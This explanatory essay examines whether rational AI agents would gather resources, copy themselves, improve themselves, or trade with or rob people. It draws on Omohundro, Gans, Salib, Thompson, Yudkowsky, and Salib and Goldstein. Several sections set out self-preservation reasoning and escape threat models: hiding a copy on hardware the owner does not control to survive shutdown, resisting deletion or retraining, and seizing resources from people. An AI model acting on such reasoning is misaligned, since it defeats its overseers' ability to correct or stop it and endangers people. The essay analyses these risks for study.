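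A fixed budget limits the total resources an agent can use, whatever their source. Omohundro suggested giving a system values that allow it to run only on a particular piece of hardware, for a set time, with a set amount of energy and other resources. He thought such systems would likely be safe but less powerful, and unable to respond creatively to the unexpected. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed capping the energy an AI may use, including the energy used by all activity under its control.

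It is hard to say what such a cap should cover. If it covers only the electricity that the robot draws from its own socket, the robot can persuade someone to run a larger computer for it. A cap on every effect of the robot's actions would also count the computer bought by a spectator who takes up chess after watching the robot play.

The designers also have to decide whether to enforce the limit from outside the system or build it into the system's goals. Omohundro hoped to prove mathematically that a system would run only on specified hardware. The guarantee would be probabilistic, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. But a system whose goals conflict with the limit has a reason to look for places where the real hardware differs from the mathematical model. He preferred systems that want to stay within their limits and also have some built-in actions, such as switching off if anything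 is not as expected.

### Putting a price on resources

Instead of setting a cap, designers can build a penalty into the goal, such as the 0.1 per unit in the table. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) gives the general form as maximising $E[U(L) - C(L)]$, where $L$ is the option the agent chooses and $C(L)$ is the cost of that choice to others. He calls the problem formidable because finding the best choice requires many assumptions about what the terms mean.

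A price also applies to each further test, so it directly counters the certainty argument. Bostrom allowed for this by making an exception for goals that "penalize strategies that have excessively wide-ranging impacts on the world," as quoted in a blog's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020).

It is hard to choose the right price and to measure what the agent uses. In the table, any price between 0.0625 and 0.125 makes the agent stop at three units. Above 0.5 it doesn't start at all, and at a price of one millionth it continues to nineteen units. Designers can't predict where the agent will stop unless they know how quickly its gains shrink. The price must also apply to whatever the agent's helpers use on its behalf, or the agent can avoid paying by hiring them.

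Naudé describes another kind of price, one on thinking. The agent starts with default probabilities for its choices, $p_0$, and deliberation changes them to $p$. It then maximises a weighted combination,

$$(1-\beta)\,E[U] - \beta\, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. Economists use such models to describe agents with limited computing power. As a restraint on acquisition, it would keep an agent close to its defaults, which is useful if they are harmless. It wouldn't limit an agent that by default takes whatever it can reach, because it charges for changing course and not for the resources themselves.

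### Settling for good enough

In 1956 Herbert Simon suggested that decision-makers often *satisfice*, meaning they accept any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An AI could do the same if, for example, its designers told it to stop once it was 95% sure it had made its million paperclips.

According to Danaher's essay for the IEET, Bostrom replied that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95% in a way people find natural. In the table, an agent that needs only an 85% chance of success can stop at three units, but four units or four billion would also meet the standard. Building a second AI that maximises paperclips without limit might meet it too. Satisficing removes the agent's reason to prefer a larger plan but gives it no reason to prefer a smaller one. If the designers tell it to take the cheapest plan that is good enough, they have to define "cheapest", which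 brings back the problems of pricing.

Naudé cites the AI researcher Jessica Taylor on the shortcomings of these proposals. In 2016 Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, an agent that picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might take in its place. If a person who was asked to make paperclips would seize a factory one time in a million, this agent would do so at most ten times in a million. The guarantee weakens as the fraction shrinks, and an agent that picks from the best ten-thousandth might seize the factory one time in a hundred.

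Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought all this was unnecessary, because one could tell the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disrupting the world. The commenter argued that an AI that can't understand the second half of that instruction probably can't understand "make ten paperclips" either. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that an AI may understand what its programmers meant and still not care, because its final goal is whatever they actually built into it. The commenter has a point about systems that try to follow plain-language instructions, but careful wording doesn't settle whether developers can reliably make a system care about the whole instruction.

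In 2025 Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. He showed that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions affect the chance that someone switches it off early. That removes one reason to gather resources, but the agent could still want them to make more paperclips in whatever time it has, so limiting how much it gathers would also require a bounded goal or a price.

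Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose reported in 2025 on how language models handle goals that call for the right amount of something, as a body needs the right amount of water. In long text simulations, the models often did well at first but later began increasing a single quantity without limit. The simulations were simple and gave the models nothing real to acquire, so they are weak evidence about what an AI would do with a bank account or a data centre. But they do suggest that a system can be instructed to pursue a satiable goal and still not act as if it had one.

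## When would a rational agent copy itself?

A chess robot that acquires a second computer can use it to search more positions in its current games, or to run a copy of its own program that plays more games. A copy could double the number of games, while extra searching soon stops helping much. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* estimates that a chess program's rating grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of processors.

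*Self-replication* means that an AI system makes another running copy of itself. Building an improved successor doesn't count, nor does saving a backup without running it.

Omohundro's third reason for making copies, after insurance and extra work, was that a system can protect itself by spreading them across different places, since most damage is local.

### Whose games count?

Self-Aware Systems (2007), the website of Omohundro's company, carries a talk in which he gave the robot the utility function "the total number of games it wins in that future." This leaves open whether a copy's wins count. Omohundro later distinguished four versions of the goal, and a copy is worth something different under each:

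| Whose games count | What a copy is worth to the robot |
|---|---|
| The original program on its original hardware | Nothing as a player, though it might help as a guard or assistant |
| The original and its modified versions | A possible replacement, if a copy counts as a version of the original |
| The original, its copies and other systems it creates | Insurance, plus every game the copy wins |
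| Good chess by anyone | The same, but any equally good and committed player would do as well |

He expected the robot to protect itself most strongly in the first case, where nothing can replace the original. In the third, he expected it to make as many copies as it could, as fast as possible, and to give less weight to losing a few.

Even the narrowest goal, which counts only the robot's own wins, can be read in two ways. If the goal identifies the original machine by its serial number, a copy would also want that machine to win and would willingly work as its assistant. But if the goal is "win as many games as I can", the copy takes "I" to mean itself. The two robots then have different goals, although they run the same program, and each has a reason to take the other's computer.

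### What a copy is worth as insurance

Take an agent whose goal is worth 1 if at least one running instance of the agent survives to carry it out, and 0 otherwise. Each instance survives with probability 0.9, whatever happens to the others. With $n$ instances, the chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.1^n$:

| Instances running | Chance that at least one survives | Gain from the last one |
|---|---|---|
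| 1 (the original) | 90% | – |
| 2 | 99% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.009 |

If making a copy costs 0.01, the agent makes one and stops, because a second would add only 0.009. If the agent later lost one of its two instances, it would have a reason to replace it, but still no reason to run three.

This assumes that the copy stays loyal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it becomes a rival and ruins the goal completely. Copying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.881, which is less than the 0.9 the agent has without the copy. The agent would copy itself only if the risk of betrayal were below about 8%.

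The example also assumes that the instances fail independently. That is reasonable for failures caused by fires or broken disks if the instances are in different cities, but a company that decides to withdraw an AI system can stop all the instances it runs, wherever they are. If the whole 10% risk comes from such a decision, a copy adds nothing. If nine of the ten percentage points come from it, a copy can remove at most the remaining percentage point of risk, which is worth no more than the copy costs.

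To protect itself against being shut down by its owner, the agent would need a copy on a computer that the owner doesn't control. Making that copy takes effort, and the attempt may provoke the shutdown that the agent was trying to survive. If there is a 10% chance that people find the hidden copy and shut down both, the calculation is the same as for the disloyal copy, and the agent is better off not making one.

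A stored backup would provide much of the same insurance. It uses almost no electricity and can't turn into a rival while it sits on a disk. But someone or something has to start it, so it is more useful to an agent whose owners want it back after an accident than to one whose owners want it gone.

### When every copy's work counts

An agent has reason to make many more copies of itself if its goal includes what the copies produce. Suppose each copy of the chess robot needs its own computer and wins 1,000 games a year, and the original could have won 200 games in the time it takes to get that computer. The hundredth copy then adds a net 800 wins in its first year, just as the first copy did. Since copies can also copy themselves, ten rounds of doubling turn one robot into 1,024.

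The robot stops copying itself only when getting another computer would take away more wins than it would add, or when the robot runs out of good opponents. It might not run out, because the copies are good players and can play each other, and one of them wins every game that isn't a draw.

This is the case that best supports Omohundro's prediction of rapid self-replication. It requires a goal that counts the copies' wins and keeps valuing further ones. If the robot only wants 1,000 wins in total and can get them by itself, a copy is useful at most as insurance. (Self-copying systems might also spread simply by outnumbering the others, but that wouldn't depend on what any of them wanted.)

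### An AI that can't control its helper

The best-known economic argument that an AI would restrain itself is in Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). Gans considered an AI built to make paperclips and concluded that, under certain assumptions, it would not take all the world's resources because it would need help from another AI that it couldn't control.

He started from a *jungle economy*, a model in which power replaces voluntary exchange. People are ranked by strength, from 0 to 1. Anyone can take everything weaker people have and lose nothing by taking it, and the weak can't band together. The person with strength $s$ starts with $f(s)$ units of resources, and the AI starts with none.

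Under Proposition 1, the AI takes everything if it is stronger than every human and would still gain from the last unit of resources. If extra resources stop helping its goal before then, it leaves some. At first an AI might be able to use only certain metals and machines, so Gans also lets it invest in research that allows it to turn more kinds of resources into paperclips. It invests until one more unit spent on research would add only one unit of usable resources.

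The AI has no special power when someone first switches it on, so the next step is to let it buy some. Reaching strength $y$ costs $c(y)$ and allows the AI to take everything held by people weaker than $y$. It chooses $y$ to maximise

$$\pi_A\!\left(\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)\right)$$

where $\pi_A$ is the utility it gets from the resources it has left after paying for its power.

Proposition 2 gives two conditions under which the AI reaches $y = 1$ and takes from everyone. One is that $f(s) > c'(s)$ at every strength $s$, where $c'(s)$ is the cost of a little more power. At each level, the next person then holds more than the AI must spend to become able to rob them. The other is that $f'(s) \le c''(s)$ everywhere and $f(1) > c'(1)$. This implies the first, because the net gain from a little more power then never rises as $s$ increases and is still positive at $s = 1$. The AI must also be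 able to pay for each increase in power from what it has already taken, so its first step has to be free.

For example, suppose everyone holds the same amount, so that $f(s) = 1$ and the total is 1. If power costs $y^2/4$, even the last bit of power costs only half as much as it brings in, so the AI takes everything and nets 0.75. If power costs $y^2$, the AI stops at $y = 0.5$ and robs only the weaker half of humanity.

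So far the AI has been able to increase its own power directly. Gans then added two assumptions:

- *A1.* An AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals.
- *A2.* Improving its power requires capabilities for accumulating power.

He justifies A1 by the division of labour. An AI that specialises in one mental task should do it better than one that also has to run a paperclip factory. Together, the assumptions mean that the paperclip AI can gain power only by switching on a specialist whose goal is power.

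This puts the paperclip AI in the same position as the people who built it. Gans defines a *control problem* by three conditions: the creator and the new AI have different interests, the new AI is more powerful than the creator, and the new AI wants more resources than the combined holdings of the creator and everyone no stronger than the creator. When all three are met, the creator loses everything.

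Proposition 3 is that, under A1 and A2, an AI that isn't itself a power specialist will never switch one on. The specialist would spend every resource it could reach, including the paperclip AI's, on gaining more power. Requiring the specialist to hand over any surplus wouldn't help, because there would be none. The paperclip AI can make some paperclips without the specialist and none with it, so it leaves the specialist off. The paperclip AI will still employ research specialists, since they don't accumulate power and it can withhold resources from them. On this account, the AI remains too weak to take anything by force and has to get its resources through voluntary trade.

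### How certain is betrayal?

Proposition 3 follows if the specialist is certain to take everything. If betrayal is only likely, the result depends on how much the paperclip AI has to lose. Suppose it can make 10 paperclips alone and 1,000 with a loyal specialist, and values every paperclip equally. It then switches the specialist on unless the chance of betrayal is above 99%. An AI that could make 900 alone would refuse if the chance were above 10%. The argument is therefore least reassuring about an AI that has almost nothing, as the AI in the model does at the start.

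*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* has a similar formula for an AI that is trying to take over from humanity and doesn't mind risk. It won't go through extensive self-improvement if

$$p_1 > p_2 \times p_3$$

where $p_1$ is its chance of success without the improvement, $p_2$ is its chance afterwards and $p_3$ is the chance that it gets through the process without destroying itself. An AI with a 60% chance now and a 90% chance afterwards needs better than two-to-one odds of coming through safely. One with a 1% chance now would accept much worse odds. The same paper expects AI systems to prefer slow and safe changes, and to choose drastic ones only when they are at risk of termination.

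The paperclip AI might also try to make its specialist loyal by giving it the goal of collecting resources for paperclips. Gans answered this with a version of Bostrom's certainty argument. The specialist can't be sure that nobody will need it again or that it has enough power, so it doesn't switch itself off and keeps using resources that could have become paperclips.

That answer seems weaker than the proposition it is meant to support. The paperclip AI could give the specialist the same goal it has, that there should be as many paperclips as possible, so that the specialist would seek power only as a means to that goal. The specialist would then have no reason to keep resources that would be better turned into paperclips. If both AIs value all paperclips equally, their interests don't conflict, so there is no control problem by the paper's own definition.

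Gans also discussed an AI that becomes more powerful by learning, without creating a separate specialist. If it can stay committed to its original goal as it changes, A1 fails and Proposition 2 applies again, so the AI may take everything. He said that his paper couldn't settle whether an AI can stay committed in this way. Whether an AI would take everything therefore depends largely on whether it can pass on its goal intact to a helper or to its future self.

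### Would an AI trust an improved version of itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argued that a rational agent usually couldn't pass on its goal. He praised Gans's paper but thought it relied on two strong assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower specialists, and that it can't align them, meaning make their goals match its own. He cited a 2017 review of AI safety papers that had called these assumptions highly debatable. He tries to show that alignment is difficult instead of assuming it.

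People have reason to fear a more capable AI because it may have different goals and want their resources. Salib points out that an AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor. The AI seems to have one advantage over people, because it could train its successor with its own *objective function*, the rule its programmers wrote down to score its behaviour during training.

But training a successor with the same rule may not give it the same goal. Suppose the rule rewarded the first AI for making paperclips, and the AI made them by bending metal. It may have come to value the bending itself. The successor might find that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would then make more paperclips, but the first AI doesn't value paperclips for their own sake, and the successor would cast metal that the first AI wants to bend.

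AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and Salib describes an experiment in which it occurred. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When researchers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

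Salib thinks an AI that knew about this problem would be unable to write its real goal into its successor, because what it learned is spread over billions of numerical parameters that neither it nor anyone else can interpret well enough. He concludes that a rational AI of roughly human ability would put off improving itself until it had solved alignment.

Whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: recognising that a successor might have different goals, improving themselves, and aligning the successor. Salib expects them to come in that order. He argues that an AI must understand its own goals to some degree to improve itself deliberately, and that this is enough for it to recognise the danger. Alignment should come last because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. His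 prediction is only about what the AI would choose, and he allows that people might make it more capable anyway.

The online post *AGI systems and humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* starts from the same worry, and some commenters raised objections. One quoted a summary of Gans's argument and called the claim "much too strong", since capable AI systems might not find the problem very difficult. Another expected alignment to be substantially easier for AI systems than for people, reasoning that two minds produced by machine learning should resemble each other more than either resembles a human mind. A successor's goals would then tend to be closer to its predecessor's than to ours.

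Even very similar goals may not be enough, however, because the bender and the caster still compete for metal. The first AI needs to know how much bending would happen in a world run by its successor, and there could be none.

The same discussion raises the possibility that some AI systems wouldn't much care if their goals changed. People vary a good deal in how much they care about this. Since an economically rational agent normally protects its utility function, this possibility applies mainly to systems that don't fit the economic model. Such systems might improve themselves in cases where a more rational one wouldn't.

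### Why an exact copy is different

Both arguments are about helpers or successors that differ from the original, and neither applies easily to an exact copy. A copy of a paperclip AI isn't a specialist in acquiring power. On similar hardware it is no stronger than the original, so it doesn't meet Gans's third condition for a control problem. If both value all paperclips equally, it doesn't meet the first condition either.

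Copying also avoids the obstacle that Salib describes. An AI may be unable to find its goals among its parameters, but it can copy the file without finding them, just as someone can photocopy a letter in a language they can't read. An AI that refused to train a successor because it feared what the successor would want could still copy itself. It might even copy itself more, because copies would be a safer way to increase how much it can do. The participant who thought Gans's claim was too strong also said, tentatively, that copying seemed easier than making big changes.

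Salib briefly considers exact copies and gives two reasons an AI might be cautious about making them. A large group can behave in ways that none of its members want, as companies and governments sometimes do. And if the AI's goal refers to itself, its copy is a competitor. He thinks AIs will probably have such goals by default, because training has to reward a system for what it does itself, and a system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip wouldn't learn much.

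He is right about what the reward has to depend on, but the system may still come to want something broader. If every paperclip it encountered in training was its own, wanting to make paperclips and wanting paperclips to exist would have earned it the same reward. His own examples of goal misgeneralisation show that training doesn't reliably select between goals that lead to the same behaviour. So we don't know whether a copy would be an ally or a competitor.

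Copies that start with the same goal may also end up with different ones if they continue to learn, because different experiences will change their parameters in different ways. Another participant in the discussion of *AGI systems and humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* pointed out that a language model can take on many characters depending on the text it is given, so copying the model doesn't guarantee that the same character will appear. Two copies that follow the instructions of rival companies, for example, may work against each other. To get a copy that shares its current aims, an agent built on a language model would also have to copy its instructions and memory, and then keep the copy's aims from diverging from its own.

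*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* suggests that a parent AI take precautions with its child, such as testing it, running it in a simulation first, or keeping the ability to switch it off until it has proved itself. The paper also says that even an AI that only wanted to improve itself would start by making a copy, because a program that changes the code it is currently running may crash. It is safer to modify the copy and keep the original as a fallback. One of the two eventually has to be switched off, however, and either might resist.

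Omohundro also expected some distrust among copies. He thought each would usually still want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. How much distrust an agent can tolerate depends on how safe it already is. The agent in the insurance example had a 90% chance of surviving alone and would accept a risk of betrayal of about 8%. If its owner were about to shut it down, so that its own chance was only 10%, and a copy on someone else's computer would have a 90% chance, it would accept a risk of up to 87%.

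## Would a rational agent take from others or trade with them?

Two copies that share a goal can use each other's computers without paying, because it makes no difference to the goal which of them has the machine. The owner of the second computer has other plans for it, so the chess robot has to take it, trick the owner out of it or offer something in return. The robot broke in when its only alternative was to go without the computer. It might have acted differently if it had cared about the owner, or if the computer had been for sale.

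### Rational agents can care about others

Omohundro's agent that spends its resources on world peace is as rational as his agent that seeks wealth. Amartya Sen complained in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" that other economists tended to treat consistent choice and self-interest as the same thing.

Suppose the robot's utility function counts the owner's loss of the computer as equal to 300 lost wins. The break-in succeeds with probability 0.6, so counting the owner's loss lowers the expected utility of breaking in by 180, from 1,240 to 1,060. That is still more than the 1,000 wins the robot can get by staying at home, so it breaks in. It leaves the computer alone only if the owner's loss counts for more than 400 wins.

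A robot can therefore care about people to some extent and still rob them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a similar example, in which an agent values what happens in the region where people live but may still interfere with it.

Concern for the owner does have an advantage over a rule against stealing, which Omohundro's robot could get around by hiring someone else to steal. That wouldn't work for a robot that counts the owner's loss, because the owner loses the computer whoever takes it.

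So an AI's disregard for people would come from what its goal leaves out, not from its rationality. People often write goals with such gaps because they state what they want done and take the rest for granted.

### Does intelligence lead to ethics?

In 2008 the AI researcher Mark Waser disputed this picture. He argued that ethics is "actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior" (quoted by Benson-Tilsen and Soares). Cooperation and trade help with almost any goal, just as resources do, so he expected intelligent systems to become ethical by necessity. Hall had suggested in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade.

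Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a rational agent would trade and cooperate, but only as long as it gained more that way than it could by force or other means.

An agent that keeps its promises because it needs trading partners will behave like an honest agent as long as it needs them. Waser could argue that it will need them most of the time, since an agent seldom knows which deal will be its last, and third parties notice who cheats. This is a good reason to expect cooperation among agents of similar strength, but a weaker reason to expect an agent to treat people well once they can neither retaliate nor offer it anything. Omohundro's critics and defenders disagree about what an agent would do in that situation.

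### When theft is cheaper

Omohundro expected an agent with no concern for others to trade with them, manipulate them, steal from them or dominate them, depending on how strong they were. He expected it to seek peace where it couldn't win. In 2008 he wrote that property law and human rights encourage acquiring resources through trade and discovery rather than theft and fraud.

The chess robot's choice shows how an agent's strength affects its willingness to trade. Suppose the owner would sell the computer, and the robot would have to give up 300 wins to earn the money. The robot would buy, because buying leaves it with 1,700 wins and the break-in has an expected value of 1,240. It would give up as many as 760 wins to buy the computer. But if the break-in succeeded 95% of the time, its expected value would be 1,905 wins, and the robot would give up no more than 95 to buy. The safer theft becomes,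 the less the owner can charge, and if theft carried no risk, the robot would pay nothing.

This treats theft as a single event. Theft can also cost a thief its future income, if the victims move away or stop producing.

### How Thompson's AI treats people

Thompson (2025), an economist, asks in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* how far such costs would restrain an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson starts with a world in which people can still punish the AI, then weakens their position step by step. Unlike Gans, he assumes the AI is strong enough to control any helpers it creates.

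In the first world, a government can take back stolen zinc and punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI moves first. It would like to steal, but it would rather trade than steal and be caught. People punish it only if that leaves them better off than putting up with the theft. The AI foresees this, so it trades if the threat of punishment is credible and otherwise steals. People might rationally tolerate some thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime because complete enforcement would cost too much.

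Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong for anyone to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals in other areas. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI can now steal everything, or it can *skim*, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Let $S$ be what it gets from taking everything once, $T$ what it gets in each period by skimming, and $s$ what it gets in each period after people have left. The *discount factor* $\delta$ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, so a patient AI has a $\delta$ close to 1. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

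$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to $\delta(S-s) \ge S-T$. On the left is the income the AI would lose next period because people had gone, and on the right is what it would gain now by taking everything.

People can escape by moving only if some rival AI takes less than the local one. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If all the AIs want zinc equally badly, or agree not to compete, moving won't help.

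Thompson then considers a single AI with no rivals, where people have nowhere else to go and the AI can take what it likes. He borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has an interest in its prosperity. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to produce more, so it does better to tax them and leave them enough to keep working. This holds under the same inequality, with $T$ as the tax.

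Thompson thinks such an AI would be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. But how far ahead it plans also depends on how secure its position is. An AI that expects a stronger one to displace it next year has little reason to wait, even if it has backups.

Such an AI's taxes could still be very bad for people. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that the AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education to the extent that these made them more productive.

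In the last world, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the AI takes it all. If they produce only what they need to live, there is hardly anything to steal, and an AI that wants more has to pay them in advance. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI pays if

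$$\beta E \ge I$$

where $E$ is the value to it of the trade, $I$ is the value of ignoring people and doing something else, and $\beta$ is the weight it gives to a delivery that comes later. If the zinc is worth 100 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 80, it pays as long as waiting reduces the value of the zinc by no more than a fifth.

Withholding zinc works only if people do it together and the AI cannot force them to work. It is also odd that people do better in this case, which is meant to be the bleakest, than under the tax. Trade gives them the highest payoff in the model. If withholding zinc works against an AI with one chance to steal, people could presumably try it against the AI that taxes them too, but Thompson gives them no choices in that case.

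Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't credibly threaten to punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. On this view, an AI's great power and indifference to people are not enough to cause a catastrophe.

### When the AI can do the work itself

The conclusion depends on Thompson's assumption that $s$, the AI's income after it has taken everything, is lower than the tax. That holds if the AI needs people to produce the zinc, but it may not if the AI can run the mines with its own robots.

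Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration and not taken from Thompson, that sparing people brings the AI 40 units every year forever, while seizing everything brings it 300 units once and nothing afterwards. If the AI gives each year $\delta$ times the weight of the year before, the stream of 40s is worth $40/(1-\delta)$. This is more than 300 if $\delta$ is above about 0.87, in which case the AI spares people.

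Now let the AI also draw an income from the seized resources, starting in the next period:

| The AI's own income after seizing everything, per period | It spares people if its discount factor is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.96 |
| 60 | No value is high enough |

If seizing brings in 60 units a period, it yields more than sparing people both now and in every later period, so an AI's patience doesn't protect them. A more patient AI has a stronger reason to seize, because it gives more weight to the extra 20 units in each later period.

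Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in people's zinc but pollutes their surroundings. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, if such a deal is cheap enough to define and enforce. But an AI that needs nothing people produce has little reason to accept their money, and one that wants what they own could take it.

Thompson expects the AI to leave the mining to people, even if it would be better at it, because its computing power might be worth more on problems of interstellar engineering. This argument relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

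### Hamburgers, horses and sunlight

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the principle with a person who needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, which would have taken the person 20,000 joules to make. The AI makes the two hamburgers with 10 joules and gets a video that would have taken it 20, so both are better off.

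The AI saves 10 joules by trading. But the person used 10,000 joules to make that video, enough for the AI to make 500. If the AI can take the energy safely, trade is a poor alternative. The principle assumes that each side keeps what it has, so it compares trading with not trading rather than with taking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished. He was answering the claim that superintelligent AI systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion,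 for $77. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he has no reason to hand over the money unless he wants to.

Yudkowsky argues that people could buy the sunlight with their work only if they produced more with it, by the AI's standards, than the AI could produce itself. He points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses when cars arrived. Horses could still pull things, but their work wasn't always worth the hay needed to keep them alive.

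Yudkowsky's argument applies to an AI that can take the sunlight without much risk and always has a use for more energy, which an AI with a satiable goal might not. His essay acknowledges the hopeful possibility that an AI with any concern for people could easily spare the energy they need. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive. Counting the owner's loss as 300 wins didn't stop the chess robot, because the computer was worth so much to it. An AI would give up so little by letting sunlight reach Earth that it would do so if it valued people's survival at even a billionth of its income. An AI whose goal leaves people out entirely would not value their survival even that much.

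### Contracts with an AI that could lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems of moderate power, roughly as capable as people, for which an all-out conflict would be dangerous. An AI company today owns its systems and can delete or retrain one whose goals differ from its own. An AI with such goals has reason to resist, and the company has reason to act before it can. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game between people and AI, with invented payoffs:

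| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" here includes switching the AI off or retraining it. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise never to delete the AI wouldn't help much, because people would lose something by keeping it and the AI would expect them to break it.

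Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it wishes. Each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce. In their model, an exchange is worth 3 units to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, but an attack ends trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than it would have gained by attacking.

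That figure ignores discounting. If the two sides discount the future steeply enough, no number of exchanges makes trade the better choice, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only increase the number needed. With a discount factor of $\delta$ from one exchange to the next, an endless series of exchanges is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, they can discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade, but if they trade once a year, they can discount it by only 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so the condition may be easy to meet.

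Even with contracts, peace is the best choice for each side only if it trusts the other to some degree. If people are about to attack, an AI that attacks gets 1,000 and one that goes on trading gets nothing. If the series of exchanges is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should keep the peace only if it thinks people are at least 50% likely to do the same. If the series is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Larger gains from trade therefore reduce the trust needed, and Salib and Goldstein argue that laws can also help by giving both sides a shared expectation of how the other will behave.

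They cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade and conflict found that about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But this evidence all concerns people, and none of these groups could easily have replaced the other's workers with copies of its own.

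### What the AI is short of

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal protects people in the long run only if AI systems continue to value human work. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do them because her half hour is worth $500. The lawyer is short of time, but an AI can run more copies of itself, so it is more likely to be short of the chips or electricity they need.

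Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers. If it is short of chips, every hour of computing it spends on steering a repair robot is an hour it can't spend on primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so the AI gains by hiring them for the repairs and paying them in something it has plenty of. If it is short of energy, hiring people is less attractive, because they need energy too and do less with it than the AI would. Salib and Goldstein write that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

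They and Yudkowsky largely agree on this point. Sunlight is energy, and his essay is about an AI that can use all of it and has nothing to fear from people. They disagree more about which situation to expect and how long it would last. A shortage of chips could protect people for years, but chip factories use energy and land, so an AI that learned to build them quickly might soon compete with people for both.

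Salib and Goldstein's proposal also conflicts with one of Omohundro's drives. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, because the copies could soon outnumber people and change the payoffs of the game. They would also withhold rights to self-improvement and full privacy. An AI whose goal counts the work of its copies would have to give up copying itself, its most productive investment, to keep the peace, so trade would have to offer it more than the 3,000 or 5,000 units in the table.

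### Would AI systems protect everyone's property?

In his forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Matthew Barnett (2024) wrote that an earlier version of the paper matched many of his own thoughts. He has argued that an AI that can sell its labour and keep what it earns could buy what it wants, so it wouldn't need to take over the world to get it. People could live on the capital they already own. The argument is most convincing for an AI whose wages cover its wants. An AI that always has a use for more might eventually want the capital that people live on, and whether it buys or takes that capital then depends on how much it would lose by stealing. Europeans could have bought much more of the land they wanted in the Americas, but they often took it by force.

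*Consider granting AIs freedom* describes how an AI might try to escape its limits by copying itself to hardware outside its developer's control or by asking people for rights such as owning property. People would probably see either as a sign of dangerous goals and call for tighter controls. If asking for rights leads to the same response as copying itself, the AI has less reason to ask.

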